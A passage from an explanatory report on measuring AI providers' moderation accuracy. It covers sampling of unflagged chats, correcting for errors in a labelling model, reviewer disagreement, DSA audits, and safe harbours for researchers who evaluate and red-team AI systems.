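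A sample like this contains far too many violations to represent the whole service, so the provider has to correct for the way it chose the conversations. In this invented example, 1 million conversations went unflagged:

| Score | Unflagged conversations | Sampled | Violations found | Each sampled conversation stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
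| Lower | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 8 | | 80 |

The corrected estimate is 80 violations in a million conversations, or 1 in 12,500. Dividing 8 by 2,000 without the correction would give 1 in 250, which is fifty times too high. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling by score. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person makes the final judgement on each item.

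The estimate is least reliable in the lower band, where finding a single violation would have added 990 to it, raising it from 80 to 1,070. If the classifier had correctly flagged 900 other violations, that one finding would have cut its estimated recall from 92% to 46%. Even though reviewers found none in a sample of 1,000, the band could still hold up to about 3,800 violations. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these conversations break a rule, reviewers would have to check about 38,000 and find no violations.

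A language model can read that many. Pinterest uses one to label its samples and has people check some of the labels. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But a model used for measurement also makes false positives. Suppose 0.1% of items break a rule, and the model catches 90% of those but also wrongly marks 0.1% of permitted items. It will report a rate of 0.19%, almost double the true one. If people have measured the model's error rates on a sample, the provider can correct for them:

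true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With these numbers, that is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.1%.

If 1 in 10,000 conversations violates the policy, most of the conversations the model marks will be permitted, so people should review each one. They should also check some that it passes, especially if the provider builds its classifiers and its labelling model from the same base, since both may miss the same violations. The estimate will still leave out violations that depend on facts outside the chat.

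### When reviewers disagree

Two people applying the same rule to the same text often disagree. Two reviewers labelled Bluesky posts for Majumdar and colleagues, and at first they disagreed on 31 of the 1,000 random posts. That is more than the 27 posts the team finally judged to break a rule. The reviewers also disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Most of the disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance or threats.

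The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of 1,000 conversations as violations, with only 5 in common. They agree on 97% of the conversations, mainly because both passed 965 of them. Researchers therefore often report kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In this example it is only 0.23.

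Real moderation studies have found similar results. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an overall kappa of 0.50 for its main labels. Across languages, kappa averaged 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, although reviewers agreed more than 97% of the time on both.

Written rules help reviewers agree, but they don't eliminate disagreement. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic speakers reviewed posts that Facebook had removed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they relied on their own opinions. *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a study of German political videos on TikTok, cites a common recommendation that a related agreement score be at least 0.80, or 0.66 for tentative conclusions. Its reviewers scored below both thresholds when judging whether a video was intolerant,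 even after repeated discussions and changes to their instructions.

Disagreement between reviewers can add more uncertainty than the limited size of the sample. In the ban example, suppose the first two reviewers agreed that 14 bans were unjustified and disagreed about another 40, and the third reviewer judged 10 of those 40 unjustified, bringing the total to 24. A different third reviewer could have reached any total from 14 to 54, or 3.5% to 13.5%, which is a wider range than the 95% interval. The provider should publish both ranges, because the interval covers only chance in which bans were sampled.

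A provider can also use the disputed cases to improve its rules. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), three senior content reviewers rated policy rules for clarity, and the researchers took their disagreements as a sign of where the text needed tighter boundaries. Third reviewers who settle disputes will develop their own rules for doing so. The provider should add these to the published policy so that they don't become another set of rules users can't see.

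### Private conversations and changing rules

An AI provider would be sampling private chats, whereas Pinterest samples posts. In the example of missed violations, 1,992 of the 2,000 sampled conversations broke no rule. Removing names protects users only partly, because they mention their employers, illnesses and families. If a model screens the sample first, human reviewers can read only the conversations it flags and a small number of the others.

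Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, never to take action against a user. An AI provider should follow the same rule, except when someone's life is in immediate danger. It should also delete the sample on a fixed date and limit who can open it.

The provider can't do all its sampling at the end of a half-year, because some records will have been deleted by then. OpenAI, for example, keeps temporary chats for only 30 days. Sampling every week would solve this. Some business customers are exempt from data retention, so the provider should also state how much of its traffic the sample leaves out.

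Reviewers should apply the policy that was in force when the user acted. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules in November 2026, so reviewing cases from the second half of that year requires at least two versions of each company's policy. A custom GPT that offered a virtual girlfriend clearly broke OpenAI's rules in 2024, but a reviewer using the current text might call its removal unjustified. To find out whether enforcement improved or the rules became looser, reviewers can judge some cases under both versions. Dobi and colleagues record the policy version behind each label and periodically relabel older samples so that the figures remain comparable.

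### The company or an auditor

Only the provider has a full list of its bans and the conversations behind them, so it has to supply the sample, whoever reviews it. It also has reasons to want a low error rate, and could choose a small sample, leave out an awkward category or train the reviewers to think like the original moderators. Agarwal and colleagues argue that someone outside the company should make these choices before the count begins. They also warn that the company's records won't reveal a misreading of the rules shared by the classifier, the appeals staff and the auditors.

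The DSA already requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers Article 14's rule on how services enforce their restrictions, among other duties. KPMG found that all the services in its comparison met this duty, mostly by relying on processes and controls covered by other articles, but a company can have well-documented controls and still get 6% of its bans wrong.

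Auditors can also test actual cases, which is called substantive testing. They mainly did this at Booking.com, and at Zalando they never considered the company's controls sufficient on their own. But KPMG says that audit reports were inconsistent about which method the auditors had used for each duty, so a positive opinion doesn't necessarily mean that anyone rechecked a random sample of decisions.

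Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA does not require a company to set an accuracy target in advance either. Without a target, a company that reports 94% precision has not broken any commitment. If a provider had committed to a wrongful-ban rate below 3%, the sample in the invented example would show that it had failed, because the whole interval lies above 3%.

Combining the two would probably be most practical. An auditor could draw 400 cases at random from the provider's full log, have the provider's reviewers judge them all, and then have its own staff judge 100 of them without seeing the first verdicts. The auditor's staff will sometimes disagree with each other too, a risk that *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) raises about moderation audits generally, so they should follow the same steps and publish their own rate of disagreement.

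### Outside researchers and their accounts

Outside researchers have audited blocks using test accounts, without needing the company's records. This method lets them compare providers and detect unannounced changes. But because they write or choose the requests themselves, they can't estimate how often real users are wrongly blocked. They also can't see other people's bans.

Sampling may also break the rules. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits, but it forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. A chemist who sends 500 harmless questions and counts the blocks seems to be evaluating a model, but if she sends 500 prohibited questions to count how many get through, she is probably doing unsolicited safety testing. The policy doesn't define that term, so she has to guess which tests it covers.

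Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing work. He received no warnings or refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars.

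They propose that AI companies make two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour:** The company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour:** The company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and restores any that it suspends by mistake.

Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues propose that protection depend on what people do, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other users' data alone, and that the company not be the only judge of good faith. For the technical safe harbour, they suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company that won't share that power could offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review. A company's promise would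 not protect anyone from criminal law, so researchers still could not freely test for child abuse images.

After Longpre and colleagues shared an early draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities were covered. Other existing safe harbours were much narrower and mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic also kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith.

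Progress since then has been partial. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) covered seven major developers and concluded that none offered comprehensive protection. The December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, included an indicator for whether companies disclose their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, whatever that policy says.

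In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes, and that neither responded to its request for comment. OpenAI selects members of its testing network and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith security research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, which would exclude a study of how often Claude blocks permitted requests.

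OpenAI (2026) went further in March by launching a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that aren't security flaws. Testing within the programme's scope is presumably no longer "unsolicited". But a bounty rewards people for finding individual problems, whereas measuring enforcement takes hundreds of ordinary requests, most of which will reveal nothing wrong.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI in August and found that none included a safe harbour for security research done with AI's help. Davidson and colleagues suggest that providers add a standard "Research Use" addendum to their terms, which would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. Researchers could then show an ethics board what the provider allows.

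If a provider exempts researchers' accounts from enforcement, researchers can't use those accounts to see what happens to ordinary users. For studying bans, it would be better if a university held the list of test accounts and didn't share it with the provider. The system would then warn, block and ban those accounts as usual, and the provider would restore them once the university confirmed that they belonged to the study.
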